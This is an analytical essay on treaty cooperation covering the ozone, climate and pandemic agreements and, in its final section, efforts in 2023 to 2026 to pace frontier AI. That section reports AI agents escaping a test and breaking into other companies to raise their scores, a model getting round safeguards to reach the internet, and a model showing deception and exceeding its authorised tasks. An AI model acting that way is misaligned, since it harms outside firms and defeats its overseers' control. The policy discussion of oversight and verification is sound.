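The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to cut its use whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion. They would save it over $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and close to $3.6 trillion if others joined. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and chemical companies, led by DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

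Other countries had less to gain, and for them the treaty's incentives mattered more. A non-member could not buy CFCs from members or sell to them, and each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. China and India, which expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, joined only after the richer members agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of the substitutes. Every country in the world is now a member of the protocol. The trade restrictions resemble the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, but were easier to apply because they covered only a few chemicals and products.

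Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs, though not always quickly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. Researchers used data from measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

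Cutting carbon emissions under the Kyoto Protocol was expensive, affected every part of the economy and brought most of its benefits to other countries, so the prisoner's dilemma describes it well. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments could monitor compliance fairly well from records of fuel use, but punishing a breach was harder. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But it would also help negotiate its target for that period, so it could ask for an easy one, or it could leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that this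 would save C$14 billion, and Canada paid no penalty.

The 36 countries that remained all met their targets, some by buying credits from others. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it appears, because emissions in the former communist countries had collapsed with their industries after 1990, the year from which the treaty measured cuts, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. World emissions of carbon dioxide still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

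The Paris Agreement solved Kyoto's participation problem by requiring much less, and nearly every country joined. Each country chooses its own target and has to report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time without a penalty. Because countries choose their own targets, many have probably promised little more than they would have done anyway. In an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels, individual commitments of this kind also produced less cooperation than a uniform one.

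Forecasts of warming have nevertheless come down since 2015, partly because the price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. A country doesn't need a treaty to make it install solar power when solar is cheaper than coal. Cheap substitutes changed countries' incentives, as they had with CFCs. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere did much to lower the price, and some of those governments acted partly because they had climate targets, so the agreements may have helped indirectly.

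### Pathogens and vaccines

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. It cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027.

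The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which countries where a new disease appears quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and the companies that use them provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. But a country cannot take back a sequence once it has released it, and the vaccines may come a year later, when rich countries are competing for them. This commitment problem also arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that it could not afford.

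Reporting an outbreak can also bring immediate losses. When scientists in southern Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. If such bans do a country 5 units of harm and it has been promised vaccines worth 10 units, reporting is worthwhile only when the country thinks the promise has at least an even chance of being kept. A contract signed in advance raises that chance, which is why almost every regional group called for binding contracts with manufacturers in September 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

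The African countries have gone further and proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with that country or region and a contract with the WHO on sharing benefits. Algeria, speaking for the group in November, said that access and benefits must be on an equal footing (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warns that the dispute could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

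The details decide who bears the risk. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes a disagreement over timing. Many developed countries want a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Others want to assess the risk first, since scientists may find such a pathogen in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody yet. Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks, without promising to share products until there is a pandemic. One delegate from a developing country said that without contracts and early benefits, his side could not accept a duty to share pathogens.

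Some promises would also be easier to check than others. Everyone can see whether a company has delivered vaccines, but a government can hide an unusual virus until it spreads. Rich countries therefore have reason to want strict reporting rules, while poorer countries have reason to want the benefits fixed in advance, because they would be in a weak position to demand them during a pandemic.

Countries often share information about outbreaks without a treaty. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and South Africa reported Omicron promptly even though doing so was likely to hurt the country. Rich countries and companies were much slower to share vaccines in 2021. The annex would therefore probably change vaccine distribution more than the speed of reporting, at least while governments still trust each other enough to report. The United States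 left the WHO in January 2026 and has many of the leading manufacturers, so the annex will also have a large gap if the country stays outside it.

### What a small and self-selected record can show

Vaynman's count of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 is large enough for statistics, but only a few of them have involved great powers and weapons that mattered greatly to them. Governments also choose which treaties to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states tend to sign agreements that ask little more of them than they would do anyway, so high rates of compliance can coexist with very little cooperation. Canada, for example, doesn't count as a failure under Kyoto because it withdrew first.

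Selection can also make arms treaties look weaker than they are. Rivals seldom negotiate over weapons that neither wants to build, so arms treaties appear mostly where there is a temptation to race. They may therefore fail more often than agreements on postal services even if they are equally well designed. A treaty that eventually collapses can still be useful, as the Washington limits were in sparing the parties the cost of a battleship race for 14 years.

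The Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions, payments to poorer countries and cheap substitutes, and the Kyoto Protocol was much weaker on all three. Two treaties are far too few to show which of these features mattered most to Montreal's success. Evidence about what each party wanted and when it changed its mind is more useful here than a comparison of outcomes. The American cost estimates suggest that the United States, the largest user, would have acted without trade restrictions, and the conduct of China and India suggests that payments mattered for them.

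The shift to cruisers after 1922 and to multiple warheads after 1972 can be studied in the same way. Naval designers worked to the 10,000-ton limit, and missile designers put more warheads on each permitted launcher. Their plans show how the limits affected what they built, though nobody can know how many battleships or missiles there would have been without the treaties.

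## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. None of the leading companies paused. By the summer of 2026, many people inside those companies wanted at least the means to slow down. Firms and states are racing at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete under American law, which could restrain all three, but no government has authority over both the United States and China.

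### The employees' statement

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on the test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

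The signatories feared that once AI can do AI research by itself, progress may become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

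Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* framed the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that slows down alone also loses out in a stag hunt. The two differ in whether a company would still race ahead if it knew that its rivals had slowed down, and the signatories did not say. The "technical and governance tools" they requested would cover either case, since they could include penalties as well as ways to prove restraint.

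### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow down now. One reason was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

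His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

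Anthropic committed only to the first step, and only its own promise binds it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.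 The law would also block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and would try a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new leading models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. None of these measures is legally binding, and Anthropic could reverse any of them.

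In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. If the 14-day wait lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the legal wait are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because a wait that applies to every new model adds up in a way that a single late start does not.

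In Kydd's theory of reassurance, a gesture is convincing only if a rival who meant to race would refuse to make it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Lifland is roughly right, a company could make this gesture and still intend to race. Admitting evaluators is better evidence of restraint, since a company racing in secret would have something to hide from them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress also makes pacing break down.

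### OpenAI's position

On 2 June, before the employees' statement appeared, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework to govern the most capable American systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses this blueprint. OpenAI also helped shape the wording of the July statement, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. When the company endorsed the statement, it placed that need "at some point in the future".

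By the end of November OpenAI's leaders were more specific. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. They wrote that people must keep control of their own future. Amodei's legal wait would limit how quickly a company can use a new model to build the next one, whereas OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable a model may become. OpenAI's limit would be harder to apply than a wait measured in days, because inspectors have no agreed measure of how far a machine's intelligence exceeds a person's.

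OpenAI's conduct in 2026 can be interpreted in more than one way. On 29 September, Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day it launched a range of more independent AI products, and the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Basu (2026) describes that day in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

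### Companies that held back

The table lists cases in which a company slowed down without an agreement, so it is not true that no company could slow down alone.

| | What the company held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | Model training, for a time | Its agents had broken into other companies |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got round safeguards to reach the internet |
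| **OpenAI, September** | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
| **Anthropic, November** | The start of training for its next model | Stronger security and alignment; no incident |
| **Anthropic, November** | General release of new leading models | Its tools for detecting misuse needed improvement |

Alignment here means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had given up GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, which said the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision is the clearest evidence against a simple race, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and could have sold the finished model.

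However, a company could lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke the government if it sold a model that deceived its users or broke into other firms. OpenAI may therefore have acted in its own interest, like an airline in Kunreuther and Heal's model that screens its bags whatever the others do. Its decision doesn't show that a company would give up as much to prevent a harm that fell mostly on others. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set it back by only weeks.

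Anthropic's training delay is different because no incident forced it. Yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things can move a share price in one day, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

Amodei offers another reason why restraint may benefit a company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If this works as he describes, a company that adopts a safeguard loses time but gains staff, so it may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sets this example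 by staying at the front, which also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one.

Meanwhile, the race has been getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The delays so far show that a company can slow down alone for weeks, but none has been long enough for a rival to overtake it.

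### What governments and companies signed

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that companies developing leading models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

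The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of its four layers concerns the speed of development, which may be why Huang could sign it after rejecting Amodei's essay. Trump nonetheless called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". It could still be useful if a government later limited the speed of development, because outside auditors might be able to check compliance.

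Three days earlier, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the Chinese and American governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes these as incremental steps from a summit without major breakthroughs. Such a channel can stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither government can use it to find out how fast the other's companies are developing AI.

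When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at the summit that also produced the declaration on nuclear war, Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged countries to coordinate. Both were stating positions, and neither government gave anything up. Xi may be sincere, but China would also gain if coordination slowed the leading country. In Baliga and Sjostrom's model, the peaceful majority and the toughest few both claim to be doves, so the claim alone doesn't distinguish them.

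### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. The company would have the government require practices Anthropic already follows. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, similarly says that the word "frontier" serves to keep competitors out.

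This is more convincing for some of the measures than for others. Compulsory audits favour Anthropic because they cost a company less if it already has them. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leader most and gives everyone else time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would not propose one, unless it expected to lose the lead anyway.

Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires their presence and backs them with large fines. Evaluators who work inside a company by invitation may depend on it for access and hope to work for it later, and he compares them to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Such evaluators can provide information but can't enforce anything, so in a prisoner's dilemma someone else would have to punish a company they caught defecting. Amodei wants a law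 making embedded evaluators compulsory, but Congress has not passed one.

Competition law is a further obstacle, because American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has a basis in theory, since the firms in Loury's patent race could raise their joint profit by agreeing to do less research, even if they cared nothing about safety. If two AI companies agreed to slow down, an outsider could not easily tell whether they feared a disaster or wanted to save money.

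A limit set by the government avoids most of this problem because the companies do not have to agree with each other. A company can also delay its own model without consulting its rivals, as Anthropic did. Competition law is therefore a weak argument against slowing down at all, though it is a good reason to let governments set the pace.

### Losing to China

Many American officials and companies fear that China will pull ahead if the United States slows down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The United States could therefore impose that wait and probably stay ahead.

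In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he describes, so on his own figures the United States could not slow down alone for that long and stay ahead. Either China must slow down too, or the lead must grow. Amodei wants both, since he supports talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports to it. But the second aim makes the first harder. If the Chinese government saw export controls and a joint slowdown as parts of one policy, it could reasonably conclude that the purpose was to keep China behind, as the naval ratio of 1922 kept Japan behind.

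Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, not one or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mainly about how long safety will take, which the game theory above can't settle.

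Nobody knows where the danger begins either. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who he says should stop, not just slow down a little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. A fourteen-day delay for each would total 84 days. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment gives the driving comparison some support, since cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for disaster lay.

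### Whether talk of a race creates one

The White House said in its AI plan of July 2025 that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such language could be dangerous even if no race was under way. In a stag hunt, a government that announces a race makes its rival less confident of mutual restraint, so a rival that would have held back may arm instead.

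The argument applies better to governments than to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers and investors whatever anyone called the competition. The language did not determine American policy either. In the summer of 2026 the same administration restricted the release of several leading American models, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its own for several weeks. The employees' statement may carry a little of the same risk, because a company that reads it and learns that nobody can slow down alone has less reason to expect the others to hold back.

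### A verified halt

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Members would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored sites and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier. The researchers thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

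The draft treaty would require far more of states than Amodei's plan does, but parts of it would be easier to check. His last principle requires somebody to judge whether each model's safety has kept up with its capability, whereas inspectors under the treaty would mostly count chips and measure computing. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In this respect chips resemble the plants that produce material for bombs, which Coe and Vaynman found easier to monitor than the bombs themselves.

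Arms control also gives reasons for caution. Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips are doing. Finding out may require access to the software, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Competition also tends to move to whatever a treaty leaves out, as it did to cruisers after 1922 and to multiple warheads after 1972. In AI, it would probably move to research on getting more from less computing. If such research cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 after four years, few enough to hide. The draft treaty bans this research for that reason, but research by a few people is much harder to detect than a data centre.

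Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that states could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons, but only if they prepared in advance. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could quickly extend once governments wanted a treaty. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* likewise urges governments to use arms-control experience to design checks that can work between rivals with little trust in each other, and calls for a United Nations process to start before the next major leap in AI.

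The employees who signed the July statement asked for this kind of preparation. The incident channel between China and the United States could help the two governments get used to exchanging sensitive information about AI, but it gives neither a way to inspect a data centre.
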